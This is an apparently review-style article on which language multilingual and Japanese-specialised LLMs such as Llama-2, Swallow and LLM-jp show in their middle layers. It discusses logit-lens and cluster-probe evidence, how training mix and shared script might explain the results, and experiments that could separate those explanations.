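Changing the last few layers is thus enough to switch the output to Japanese without harming the mathematics. This doesn't show that the last layers alone determine the language, because training a random selection of layers also produced Japanese text, although it ruined the answers. On French problems, training a random selection left the share written in French at 8%.

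The researchers also report that the middle layers looked the same after training, and they take this as evidence that the model's reasoning was unaffected. But this result was inevitable, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones on the same prompt. More interestingly, a model can go from almost never writing Japanese to always writing it while processing the prompt identically up to its last few layers.

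### Shared across languages, but not free of language

In those middle layers, Qwen-3-32B's hidden states for parallel prompts were very similar. Cosine similarity to the English version was near 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. BLOOM's values were 0.97 to 0.99. Since BLOOM showed hardly any English, a model can apparently represent different languages similarly without English words becoming prominent.

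Hidden states can be very similar across languages and still contain enough information to identify the language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the hidden states of each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B and trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the result. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at all 16 layers. A classifier can tell languages apart by small differences if those differences are consistent.

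This fits Wendler and colleagues' explanation of low token energy, in which the hidden state keeps information about language that the logit lens doesn't reveal. It also limits what one can conclude from their first phase, where "no language leads" means only that no language's words are decodable yet. The model may still clearly represent the language of the input.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), Tezuka and Inoue compared hidden states across several languages and found that they converged towards the middle layers and separated again at the end. The hidden states for Japanese and Korean did not fully converge with the others, even in the middle layers.

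## Which language do Japanese-specific models show when they process Japanese?

When Japanese-specific models complete a Japanese sentence, their middle layers show clearly more Japanese than Llama-2's do. In Swallow, which continues Llama-2's training on mostly Japanese text, Japanese words appear alongside English ones. In LLM-jp, which was trained on both languages from the start, Japanese dominates and almost no English appears. The evidence comes mainly from one group of researchers, and it shows the difference between the models more clearly than the cause of that difference.

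### The study and its versions

Zhong and colleagues first published their comparison as a preprint in August 2024. It covers Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp-v2.0, each with 13 billion parameters. A conference paper from March 2025, *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, uses the same three models. For the longer version in the *Findings* of the ACL 2025 conference, Zhong and colleagues replaced LLM-jp-v2.0 with the newer LLM-jp-3-13B. They also added one continued-pretraining model and one balanced model for each of Chinese, French and Arabic.

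Two of the tasks, cloze and repetition, use prompts entirely in Japanese. For the cloze task, GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 166 test words that began with the word, and the researchers replaced the word with a blank. One description, in translation, is "'__' is a basic rule or belief", and the answer is 原則 ("principle"). Each prompt begins with solved examples, two in the cloze task and four in the repetition task. The *Findings* version no longer treats repetition as a separate task, but includes it in the translation results as the case where the source and target languages are the same.

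At each layer, the researchers recorded the whole-word probabilities of the Japanese answer and its English translation, then averaged each over the 166 words. The 95% confidence intervals in their graphs reflect variation among the words, but not how much the result would change if someone trained another model the same way.

### What the models were trained on

These are the training mixes that Zhong and colleagues list:

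| Model | Starting point | Tokens | English | Japanese | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | from scratch | 2,000 billion | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% |
| Swallow | Llama-2 | 100 billion | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | from scratch | 300 billion | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| LLM-jp-3 | from scratch | not listed | 45.8% | 48.6% | 7.4% |

The percentages for LLM-jp-3 add up to 101.8%, so at least one must be wrong. The error is too small to affect the comparison, since the English and Japanese shares would still be close.

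The Swallow figures match those that its developers, Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), report in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*. They trained Llama-2 on about 100 billion more tokens. Half of the English share was web text and half scientific papers, and the Japanese came almost entirely from the web. They included English to reduce the risk that the model would forget what it had already learned. The percentages cover only this second stage, not the two trillion tokens of Llama-2's original training.

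LLM-jp-v2.0 was trained on 255 billion tokens, not 300 billion, according to the project's own report, *LLM-jp* (2024). About 131 billion of these are Japanese (roughly 52%), 114.5 billion are English (45%) and 8.7 billion are computer code (3%). The 300 billion figure probably belongs to the previous model, v1.0, which was trained on 270 billion tokens plus a final 27 billion of higher quality. "Balanced" is still a fair description of v2.0, although its training data contains slightly more Japanese than English.

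The three models in the preprint also share the basic Llama architecture. Swallow inherits it from Llama-2, and the LLM-jp project switched to it from a GPT-2 design for v2.0. Layer 25 is therefore at the same relative depth in all three models.

### Results on Japanese prompts

On the Japanese cloze task, English has the highest probability in Llama-2's middle layers, as Wendler and colleagues had found for other languages. Swallow gives Japanese a noticeable probability in those layers too. In LLM-jp-v2.0, Japanese dominates, and English is nearly absent on both the cloze and repetition tasks. Zhong and colleagues plot these results without listing the values, so the order of the languages is more certain than the size of the gaps between them.

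| Model | Middle layers on Japanese prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English leads |
| Swallow | English and Japanese both visible |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | Japanese leads, with almost no English |

Swallow is the hardest of the three to classify. The preprint describes English as generally the more probable of Swallow's two latent languages, but doesn't rank them separately for Japanese prompts. When Swallow translates into Japanese, English usually peaks at about layer 25 of 40. If English also leads on the cloze task, Swallow's latent language in the strict sense is still English, with Japanese a visible second. "Swallow uses Japanese as a latent language" and "Swallow's latent language is English" could then both describe the same curves.

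The result for LLM-jp is clearer, and it also held for a second model, LLM-jp-3. In the *Findings* version, Zhong and colleagues report that balanced models rely mainly on their own language from the early layers onwards and use little English. LLM-jp-3 follows this pattern on Japanese prompts. In its 2024 report, the project said it was preparing a corpus of about two trillion tokens for its next models, about eight times the training text of v2.0. The corpus would include some other Asian languages as well as Japanese, English and code. Both models come from the same project, so they are not independent evidence, but the Japanese result doesn't depend on a single training run.

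The cloze result is stronger evidence than the repetition result, because even Llama-2 favoured Estonian over English when the task was only to repeat an Estonian word.

Bayazit and colleagues found that methods which decode hidden states into words show a stronger English bias than a method based on the geometry of the hidden states. Such a bias would make Japanese harder to detect, which makes its lead in LLM-jp more notable. But they also found that decoding shows sharper differences between languages. The near absence of English may therefore partly reflect the method, and the hidden states could be more mixed than the curves suggest.

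Both the question and the answer in a Japanese cloze prompt are in Japanese, so finding Japanese in LLM-jp's middle layers is less surprising than finding English in Llama-2's. A model that reached its answer early would also show Japanese there. The cloze result is good evidence that LLM-jp has no English phase like Llama-2's, at least none that the logit lens can detect, but it does not show whether Japanese plays the role in LLM-jp that English plays in Llama-2. Testing that requires prompts in which Japanese is neither the source nor the target language.

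### Dialects within Japanese

The 166 test words come from a database of kanji vocabulary, so they are of little use for studying the particles and verb endings that often distinguish one regional dialect from another. 平川 (Hirakawa), 坂井 (Sakai) and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to look for these features from the dialects of Kansai, the region around Osaka, and Tohoku, in the north-east of Japan. Their conference paper, *大規模言語モデルにおける方言生成過程の内部機序分析* ("Analysis of the internal mechanisms of dialect generation in large language models"), did not go through peer review.

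They tested smaller models than Zhong and colleagues, all in versions trained to follow instructions: LLM-jp-3 with 3.7 billion parameters, Swallow with 7 billion, and a third Japanese-specific model, Sarashina-2.2, with 3 billion. For each model they made a list of dialect markers in three steps:

1. They split dialect texts and ordinary Japanese conversations into tokens with the model's own tokenizer.
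2. They kept tokens that occurred in the dialect texts but not in the conversations.
3. They narrowed these down to function words such as particles, conjunctions and verb endings, and built sequences of one to three tokens from them.

The researchers then ran real dialect sentences through the models. The prompt described the speaker, for example as a woman in her seventies from the Osaka and Kobe area who always speaks natural Kansai dialect. They decoded the three most probable tokens at every position and layer, joined them to the preceding text and checked for matches with the list. The preceding text always came from the actual sentence, not from the model's own predictions.

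Dialect markers first appeared in the middle layers, for instance at layer 19 or 23, and never for the first time in the last layer. In all three models, the number of matches had a local peak around the middle, then varied somewhat differently in each model before rising again towards the end. The probability of the top token generally increased with depth. Hirakawa and colleagues suggest that the middle layers produce several stylistic options and the later layers select among them.

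Their control experiment makes this less certain. They ran ordinary Japanese conversations through the models and, using the same list of markers, again found a local increase in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the models process style in general this way. But part of the increase could just mark the depth at which short pieces of Japanese become decodable. The most frequent Tohoku matches in two of the models include single hiragana characters such as ど and べ, which are common in all kinds of Japanese.

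The experiment also counted only matches with the dialect list, so it doesn't test whether dialect passes through standard Japanese, which would be the closest parallel to the English phase in Llama-2. To test that, the researchers would have to compare the probabilities of equivalent expressions, such as Kansai やろ and standard だろう, at each layer.

In a separate test, they measured how well LLM-jp-3 predicts each kind of text. Perplexity is a measure of this, with lower values for more predictable text:

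| Text | Sentences | Median perplexity | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Japanese | 1,500 | 204.8 | 478.9 |
| Kansai dialect | 3,545 | 124.9 | 300.4 |
| Tohoku dialect | 649 | 293.2 | 641.1 |
| Tohoku rewritten in standard Japanese | 649 | 133.9 | 914.4 |

The Tohoku texts are folk tales and the standard ones are conversations, so the first three rows differ in more than dialect. The last two rows are a better comparison because GPT-5.1 rewrote the same sentences. The median fell by more than half, which suggests that dialect made a typical sentence harder to predict. The mean rose because a few rewritten sentences had extremely high values, the highest above 180,000.

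Hirakawa and colleagues think Kansai expressions are easier for the model because they are common in its training text, although they could not measure how often either dialect occurs there. If they are right, the amount of training text differs greatly between varieties of Japanese, and a figure such as "48.6% Japanese" does not show this.

### Chinese, French and Arabic models

Zhong and colleagues tested additional models to see whether the Japanese results are part of a wider pattern. Each model completed cloze prompts in its own language. For the continued-pretraining models, the percentages again cover only the second stage of training.

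| Language | Model | Type | English | Own language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 | continued from Llama-2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Chinese | Baichuan2 | balanced | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| French | Claire-Mistral | continued from Mistral | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| French | Lucie | balanced | 33.3% | 32.1% | 34.6% |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic | continued from Llama-2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
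| Arabic | Jais | balanced | 59.0% | 29.4% | 11.6% |

The broad pattern holds. Llama-2 relies most on English in all four languages. The continued-pretraining models show their own language in the intermediate layers, but most still rely mainly on English. The balanced models use mostly their own language and little English.

Zhong and colleagues name one exception among the balanced models, Lucie, which sometimes gives English answers a higher probability than French ones. They suspect the word list is the cause. They chose English and French answers that differ, but some of the English answers are also valid French words with a similar meaning, so the "English" curve would partly measure French. One could test this by removing those words and redrawing the curves. The mixture could also be real, since Lucie was trained on about as much English as French and might be expected to use both.

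The Arabic results are harder to interpret because GPT-4 translated the words, and the researchers could not check the translations by hand or tell whether the words were the usual ones in Arabic-speaking countries. If a model gives most of the probability to a synonym, the listed word gets a low probability even when the model is processing the prompt in Arabic. Zhong and colleagues suggest this may be why Arabic scored lower in the Arabic models than they had expected.

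Jais is also not closely balanced, because it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. If the larger share of the training text decided the latent language, Jais's would be English. The *Findings* version nevertheless includes Jais in its general statement that balanced models rely on their own language. This counts against a simple majority rule, but the doubts about the Arabic word list make it weak evidence either way. Baichuan2 can't be used to test the rule because its developers have not disclosed its training mix. LLM-jp-3 is therefore the only one of the four "balanced" models with a published mix that consists mostly of two languages in nearly equal parts.

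Two of the four continued-pretraining models, ChineseLLaMA2 and Claire-Mistral, had no English in their second stage of training. If most of the four still rely mainly on English, at least one of these two does, and its reliance on English must come from the original model.

### Does the training mix decide the latent language?

In the conclusion of the *Findings* version, Zhong and colleagues no longer make their earlier claim that the training corpus mainly determines the latent language. But the claim becomes more plausible if we count all the text that each model has seen, including Llama-2's original training in the case of Swallow:

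| Model | English tokens | Japanese tokens | English per Japanese token | Middle layers on Japanese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1,794 billion | 2 billion | about 900 | English |
| Swallow | 1,804 billion | 92 billion | about 20 | both |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | 114.5 billion | 131 billion | about 0.9 | Japanese |

As the ratio of English to Japanese training data falls, the intermediate layers show less English and more Japanese. The counts are approximate because the tokenizers split Japanese differently, but the ratios differ so much that this hardly matters. Swallow and LLM-jp-v2.0 were trained on fairly similar amounts of Japanese, but Swallow was trained on about sixteen times as much English. Swallow's mixed result therefore seems to come more from its extensive earlier training on English than from too little training on Japanese.

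Still, these are only three models, and other explanations, such as the order of training, fit them equally well. Swallow learned English first and Japanese second, while LLM-jp learned them together. Perhaps a model organises its middle layers early in training, and later text changes them only in part. If so, LLM-jp's middle layers could show English if it had trained on its English text first, even with the same total mix of languages.

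Vocabulary is another possible cause. Fujii and colleagues built Swallow from Llama-2 by training it on Japanese text and adding 11,176 tokens to its vocabulary, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Llama-2 has no Japanese token longer than one character, and it represents 猫 ("cat") as three separate bytes. Swallow's larger vocabulary reduced the number of tokens needed for the same Japanese text by 56.2%.

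Splitting words into fewer pieces tends to raise their whole-word scores, but the new tokens may also affect the hidden states. For each new token, Fujii and colleagues added a row to the unembedding matrix, initially the average of the rows for the old pieces, and further training then adjusted it. Swallow could thus learn to move its hidden states towards a whole Japanese word, while Llama-2 can only move them towards the first character or byte. Some of the Japanese in Swallow's middle layers may therefore come from the new tokens rather than from the Japanese text itself. The new tokens can't explain everything, though, because English also leads clearly in Llama-2, and that lead doesn't depend on how Japanese words are split.

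The models also differ in ability. On Fujii and colleagues' Japanese tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of Swallow averaged 46.3, Llama-2 39.6 and LLM-jp-v1.0 28.9. The latent-language study used LLM-jp-v2.0, which improved on v1.0, so the gap there is probably smaller. But a model that gets fewer answers right will have lower curves in both languages, regardless of which language is dominant in its intermediate layers.

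A controlled comparison would keep the architecture, model size, vocabulary, total number of tokens and test words the same, and change only the proportion of Japanese. Ideally it would include several training runs for each mix. A second comparison would keep the mix the same and change only the order, with English first in one model and both languages shuffled together in another. Training such models from scratch is expensive, but the developers of Swallow and LLM-jp have already made some of the variants for their own tests:

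| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swallow with and without the added tokens | starting model, sources of text | vocabulary |
| Swallow trial runs with 50% and 90% Japanese | amount of continued training, about 20 billion tokens | proportion of Japanese |
| LLM-jp trial runs with vocabularies of about 50,000 and 100,000 | size, Japanese corpus | vocabulary |
| LLM-jp trial runs with 135 and 250 billion Japanese tokens | size, vocabulary, Japanese corpus | amount of Japanese |

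The developers compared these models' test scores. The added vocabulary made little difference to Swallow's scores except in summarisation, where they fell by 5–15%. The two LLM-jp vocabularies gave nearly identical results on the project's main benchmark, 0.577 and 0.576 for models with 13 billion parameters. Models with similar scores can still have different middle layers, so comparing those layers would require applying the logit lens to both models in each pair.

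*LLM-jp* also describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the project trained from scratch on the Japanese corpus used for Swallow. Comparing it with the Swallow model of the same size would nearly isolate the effect of the starting point, though the two models also differ in vocabulary and in how much English they saw during the training on Japanese.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest so far to a controlled experiment, though it doesn't include Japanese. The researchers trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the proportion of English from 90% to 20% and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. They also trained the models' tokenizers on equal amounts of each language, so that differences in vocabulary would not distort the comparison.

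Instead of decoding words, they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks from a set of simpler features. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in text of each language and calculated a score:

H = − Σ pₗ log pₗ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1

Here pₗ is the share of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. A feature equally active in two languages and never active in the other three scores about 0.43.

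In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern, and its score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that shared representations in the middle layers do not depend on a dominant language. Depth seems to matter more, because their 4-layer models did not show the pattern.

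The training mix apparently doesn't determine whether a model develops features that several languages share, but it could still determine which language's words lie closest to those features. The logit lens detects this closeness when it shows English in Llama-2 or Japanese in LLM-jp. The feature score doesn't measure it, because a feature equally active in all languages scores 1 whichever language's words it resembles. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that models trained mostly on English may still align more closely with English.

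Their experiment also shows how hard it is to hold the vocabulary constant. Even with the balanced tokenizer, Arabic words often split into small fragments, and the first layers, up to layer 3, used much of their capacity to reassemble them. Researchers who repeat the experiment with Japanese would need to check how many tokens each test word takes, because a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text in each language may still split 音楽 and "music" into different numbers of tokens.

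## What happens when these models translate or work in a third language?

On tasks that involve neither English nor Japanese, Japanese-specific models still show English and Japanese words in their middle layers. In LLM-jp, Japanese is more prominent than English when the model has to answer in Chinese, and English is more prominent when it has to answer in French. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to similarity between languages. That is a reasonable guess, but Chinese and Japanese also share many written characters, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

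### French and Chinese tasks

The 2024 preprint treats French as close to English and Chinese as close to Japanese. When a model translates "principe" into Chinese, the researchers track the probability of 原则, along with those of the English "principle" and the Japanese 原則, neither of which is the right answer or appears in the prompt. The translation prompts contain only word pairs and language names, because instructions in another language might have influenced the result. The models also completed cloze and repetition tasks entirely in French or Chinese.

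| Model | Middle layers on French tasks | Middle layers on Chinese tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English, almost no Japanese | English, almost no Japanese |
| Swallow | both, English ahead | both, English ahead |
| LLM-jp-v2.0 | English ahead of Japanese | Japanese well ahead of English |

Japanese serves as an intermediate language when LLM-jp processes Chinese, as English does in Llama-2. But it isn't the model's general intermediate language, because English appears in the intermediate layers on French tasks, even though almost none appeared on the Japanese cloze task.

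Zhong and colleagues note one exception. In translation between French and Chinese, Swallow showed more Japanese when the target was French than when it was Chinese, even though Japanese is more similar to Chinese. They suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but say this is hard to verify.

The source language may be a simpler explanation. Reversing the direction of translation changes the source as well as the target, so the prompts with a French target also had a Chinese source. A Chinese source could raise the probability of Japanese enough to outweigh the effect of the target. The researchers considered only the target in the preprint, but they varied both languages in their next experiment.

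### Varying the source and the target

For the *Findings* version, Zhong and colleagues used English, French, Chinese and Japanese as both source and target languages. This gave twelve translation directions and four repetition tasks, which they ran on Swallow and LLM-jp-3. They arranged the graphs in a grid with the languages in that order, from least to most similar to Japanese.

A target language closer to Japanese raised the probability of Japanese in the later intermediate layers when the source was fixed, and a source closer to Japanese raised it in the earlier ones when the target was fixed. Swallow consistently showed both latent languages, while one was more dominant in LLM-jp-3. The researchers describe these trends from the curves and don't report a numerical measure of the source or target effect.

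Results from other models suggest that the target language matters more than the source. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared 54 translation tasks in Aya-23, Llama 3.1 and a Chinese version of Llama-2. Being the target significantly changed a language's probability across the layers for 12 of 13 languages, while being the source did so for only 7. The study also found Japanese words in layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23 during translation from English into Chinese, although English remained the most probable language.

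An intermediate language is more prominent in some models than in others. Bayazit and colleagues ran translation prompts in nine languages, with English as neither source nor target. Llama-2 often assigned a fairly high probability to the English answer. Aya-23 did so less, and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus less still, with the probability of the target-language answer rising earlier.

### One word in three models

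Zhong and colleagues illustrate the differences with the translation of French "préparation" into Chinese 准备. They show the most probable token at each layer from layer 20 onwards:

- Llama-2 shows the English fragment "prepar" before it reaches the first byte of the Chinese answer.
- Swallow shows a mixture of "prepar" and 準備, the Japanese word for "preparation".
- LLM-jp-3 shows 準備 before it switches to Chinese.

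The Japanese word has the right meaning but is in the wrong language, since the prompt asks for Chinese. The English "flower" is similar, appearing in Llama-2's intermediate layers when it translates "fleur" to 花. The example doesn't show what happens before layer 20 or which words ranked second at each layer.

### The "Probabilistic Cascade"

In LLM-jp-3, English and Japanese can also appear one after the other. The latent language closer to the source peaks first, then declines as the one closer to the target rises, and the target language comes last. Zhong and colleagues call this sequence the "Probabilistic Cascade". For French-to-Chinese translation, the order would be English, Japanese, Chinese. For Chinese-to-French, it would be Japanese, English, French.

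The introduction uses the term for non-English-centric models in general, but the results section limits it to balanced models and names two, LLM-jp-3 and the Chinese–English model Baichuan2. In continued-pretraining models such as Swallow, the two latent languages overlap more. The *Findings* version doesn't report a cascade for the French models. Claire-Mistral showed little French in its intermediate layers and the balanced model Lucie showed more, but the French word list has known problems.

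The curves are averages over 166 words, so they don't show that any single word goes through all three stages. Suppose half the words showed English at layer 22 and then Chinese, while the other half showed only Japanese at layer 30. The averages would still show an English peak followed by a Japanese one. Counting the prompts in which English leads first and Japanese later could rule this out, but even that sequence wouldn't show that the model turns the English word into the Japanese one.

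### Is similarity the explanation?

The similarity explanation is based on very few languages. The test included only one language chosen for its closeness to English (French) and one for its closeness to Japanese (Chinese), so any other difference between French and Chinese could explain the result. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinese-specific models, but they used Japanese as the language close to Chinese, which is the same pair with the roles reversed.

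A larger study, *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason for doubt. Aya-23 and Llama 3.1 translated words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, and the researchers used the logit lens to collect correct answers that appeared in the intermediate layers in a language other than the target. English accounted for 30.7% of these answers in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama 3.1, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages. The mix of languages was "largely agnostic of the target language" until close to the final layers.

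If similarity to the target language decided the latent language, the mix should have changed with the target. However, Bafna and colleagues always gave the instruction in English, which may have made English more prominent, and they averaged over the source languages. Neither of their models was built mainly for two languages, so similarity might still decide between English and Japanese in a model that is strong in both, even if it is not a general rule for multilingual models.

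"Similar" can also mean different things. English and French descend from a common ancestor and use the same alphabet. Chinese and Japanese aren't related by descent, and their grammars differ greatly. Chinese normally puts the verb before its object, as English does, while Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence and marks the roles of nouns with particles. But the two languages share characters and many words that Japanese borrowed from Chinese. Grammar is therefore an unlikely reason for Japanese to appear when LLM-jp works in Chinese, especially since single-word prompts hardly involve grammar.

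### How shared characters affect the score

The scoring method could produce some of the pattern by itself. In this invented example, a model is about to write the Chinese word 原则, and its tokenizer splits words into single characters:

| Answer | First piece | Second piece | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese 原则 | 原: 0.80 | 则: 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Japanese 原則 | 原: 0.80 | 則: 0.30 | 0.24 |
| English "principle" | 0.05 | none | 0.05 |

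The Japanese score is almost five times the English one, largely because the Japanese word starts with the same character as the Chinese answer. The same can happen with French "principe" and English "principle" if a tokenizer splits both after "princip".

"Preparation" only partly avoids this problem. Japanese 準備 shares no character with simplified Chinese 准备, but it is also the traditional Chinese form used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. LLM-jp-3 was trained largely on Japanese and English, so 準備 is more likely to be Japanese here, but we can't be sure from the characters alone. Jinnai had the same difficulty and classified tokens only as English or non-English.

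A stricter test would use Japanese words that share no character with the Chinese answer and aren't traditional Chinese spellings. One example is 切手 ("postage stamp"), which is 邮票 in Chinese. If 切手 appeared in the intermediate layers while a model translated French "timbre" into 邮票, neither shared characters nor a shared word could explain it.

### Does script matter inside the model?

Several studies suggest that script affects how languages interact in a model. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tested whether models can answer a question in one language when the relevant knowledge comes from another. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred knowledge much better between languages that share a script, including Chinese and Japanese. Its highest score, 100, was from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet.

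*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of script directly by training models from scratch on seven languages, including Japanese and Korean, once in the original script and once in Latin letters. Sharing a script strengthened the influence of a model's first language on its second, though with only seven languages the increase in harmful influence wasn't statistically significant.

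*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) seems to contradict this. It found that training a model further on Arabic gave no special benefit to Hebrew, although both scripts mainly write consonants and run from right to left. But the finding concerns similar types of script with different letters, while Chinese and Japanese share many characters.

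Studies disagree about what happens when the script changes but the language stays the same. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for neurons in Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language. They measured the overlap between two versions of a text as the number of neurons found for both, divided by the number found for at least one. The overlap between a text in its normal script and in Latin letters was generally below 0.3. Shuffling the word order reduced the overlap much less, and for scripts such as Japanese and Chinese the overlap often exceeded 0.7.

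In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) found more sharing in Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters. On the same overlap measure, features of Gemma 3 models scored 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

How each study selected features probably explains much of the difference. Verma and colleagues kept only neurons that distinguish languages, while Karne counted every active feature, including those that represent meaning. So a model could share much of the meaning across scripts and still use script to tell languages apart. Serbian is also a favourable case, because both scripts are common in everyday use.

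### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Korean would make a useful third target. According to *CORI* (2024), Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese all share many words with Chinese through historical contact. The Korean word for "preparation" is 준비, pronounced "junbi" like the Japanese word, but it is in hangul, an alphabet with no characters in common with Japanese. Adding Vietnamese and Turkish would help to separate vocabulary from grammar:

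| Target | "Preparation" | Characters shared with Japanese | Vocabulary shared with Japanese | Grammar like Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 准备 | many | much | no |
| Korean | 준비 | none | much | yes |
| Vietnamese | chuẩn bị | none | much | no |
| Turkish | hazırlık | none | very little | partly |

If shared characters are the cause, only the Chinese target should raise the probability of Japanese in LLM-jp. If vocabulary is the cause, Korean and Vietnamese should raise it too. If grammar is the cause, Korean and Turkish should raise it, though sentences would test this better than single words. Vietnamese and Turkish might raise the probability of English because they use Latin letters, so the test should measure the probability of Japanese itself, not just which language is most probable. Since LLM-jp may know little of these languages, the test should include only words it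 can translate.

Script may not be the only factor in how much the neurons for two languages overlap. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports an overlap of 41.1% for Korean and Chinese but only 20.7% for Japanese and Chinese. However, the texts were artificial mixtures of two languages, and the researchers say the neurons may respond to the mixing itself.

Hiragana and katakana can also serve as a control within Japanese. For example, one could add じゅんび, the hiragana spelling of 準備, to the answers tracked during translation into Chinese. But Japanese text normally uses kanji for this word, so the hiragana spelling might score low even if the model is processing Japanese. *EXECUTE* (2025) also found that models only partly succeed at converting kanji into hiragana.

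Words that Japanese normally writes in katakana can help test whether the Japanese in LLM-jp's middle layers is a side effect of characters shared with Chinese. "Butter" is バター in Japanese and 黄油 in Chinese, and the two words share no characters or origin. If バター appeared in the middle layers while LLM-jp translated French "beurre" into Chinese, kanji couldn't be the cause. Shared script would become the more likely explanation if Japanese appeared only for words with kanji.

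The candidates should also include Japanese in Latin letters. In an example from *The Latin Substrate*, Llama-2 converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and its later layers show pieces of the word in Latin letters before the Devanagari. A model might likewise show "junbi" before 準備, and a test that tracked only "preparation" and 準備 would miss it.

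## Do other ways of measuring find the same latent language?

Other methods often don't find the same latent language. Bayazit and colleagues applied several probes to the same hidden states, and English appeared more strongly with the logit lens, the method behind most of the Japanese results, than with the alternatives. They tested up to 12 models and 27 languages but no Japanese-specific model, so we can only infer what their results mean for Swallow and LLM-jp.

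### Decoding words or comparing hidden states

The logit lens and the tuned lens both decode a hidden state into words. A cluster-based probe instead compares the hidden state with those that the model normally produces for text in each language.

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, proposed the version that Bayazit and colleagues later adapted. It has four steps:

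1. Run sentences in each candidate language through the model and collect the hidden states at one layer.
2. Compress the hidden states into fewer numbers, keeping 98% of the variation among them.
3. Describe each language's hidden states as a cluster with a centre and a spread, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
4. Calculate how probable it is that a new hidden state belongs to each cluster.

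With equal starting weights for all languages, the last step is:

P(language L | h) = N(h; μ_L, S_L) ÷ Σ N(h; μ_K, S_K), summed over every candidate language K

Here h is the compressed hidden state, μ_L is the centre of the cluster for language L, S_L is that cluster's spread, and N is the height of the bell curve at h. The clusters together form a Gaussian mixture.

### How one state can be both Turkish and English

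Suppose a model is reading Turkish text and the next word should be "çiçek" ("flower"). In this invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers, one for the language of the text and one for the meaning of the next word.

| Invented vectors | Language | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 3 | 4 |
| Centre of the Turkish cluster | 3 | 3 |
| Centre of the English cluster | 0 | 3 |
| Unembedding row for "çiçek" | 1 | 0.5 |
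| Unembedding row for "flower" | 0 | 2 |

The hidden state is 1 unit from the Turkish centre and about 3.2 units from the English one. If both clusters have a variance of 1 in each direction, the state has a 99% probability of belonging to the Turkish cluster.

The logit lens instead multiplies the hidden state by each unembedding row. Without normalisation, "çiçek" scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 and "flower" scores 3 × 0 + 4 × 2 = 8. The three-point difference makes "flower" about 20 times as probable, so the same state decodes to English.

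Both calculations are correct. The state is in the usual position for Turkish text, and it also points more towards an English word than a Turkish one. The model can still answer in Turkish. If a later layer raises the language number from 3 to 8, "çiçek" scores 10 while "flower" stays at 8.

### What clusters can and can't show

Shani and Basirat tested two small multilingual models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), on 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. Tokens formed distinct clusters by language in the early and late layers, but the clusters overlapped in the middle layers. In those middle layers, a token from another language belonged to the English cluster with an average probability of about 0.1. An even split among nine languages would give 0.11, so English had no special position. *LinguaMap* also found no English phase when it applied the logit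 lens to a larger BLOOM model.

Hindi was the language that stood out. When Shani and Basirat assigned each token in mGPT's middle layers to its most probable cluster, 15% to 35% of the tokens from every other language ended up in the Hindi cluster, compared with less than 5% in the English one. They have no firm explanation, but they mention Hindi punctuation and the way tokenizers split Hindi text. Hindi is unlikely to be mGPT's latent language, so the clusters evidently reflect something else.

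Shared vocabulary is another source of confusion. Shani and Basirat found that the English and French nouns that fell firmly into the other language's cluster were mostly related words, such as "decade" and "décennie", and borrowings, such as "club". Words that Japanese and Chinese share could easily cause the same problem.

Using clusters to look for a hidden English phase also has a more basic problem. The Turkish cluster consists of whatever hidden states the model produces for Turkish text. If the model processed all Turkish text in an English-like way, with only a small but consistent difference from real English, those states would still define the Turkish cluster, and the probe would classify them as Turkish. A high probability for the prompt's own language therefore shows that the hidden states distinguish that language from others, but doesn't establish that the model works in that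 language.

### How Bayazit and colleagues compared the probes

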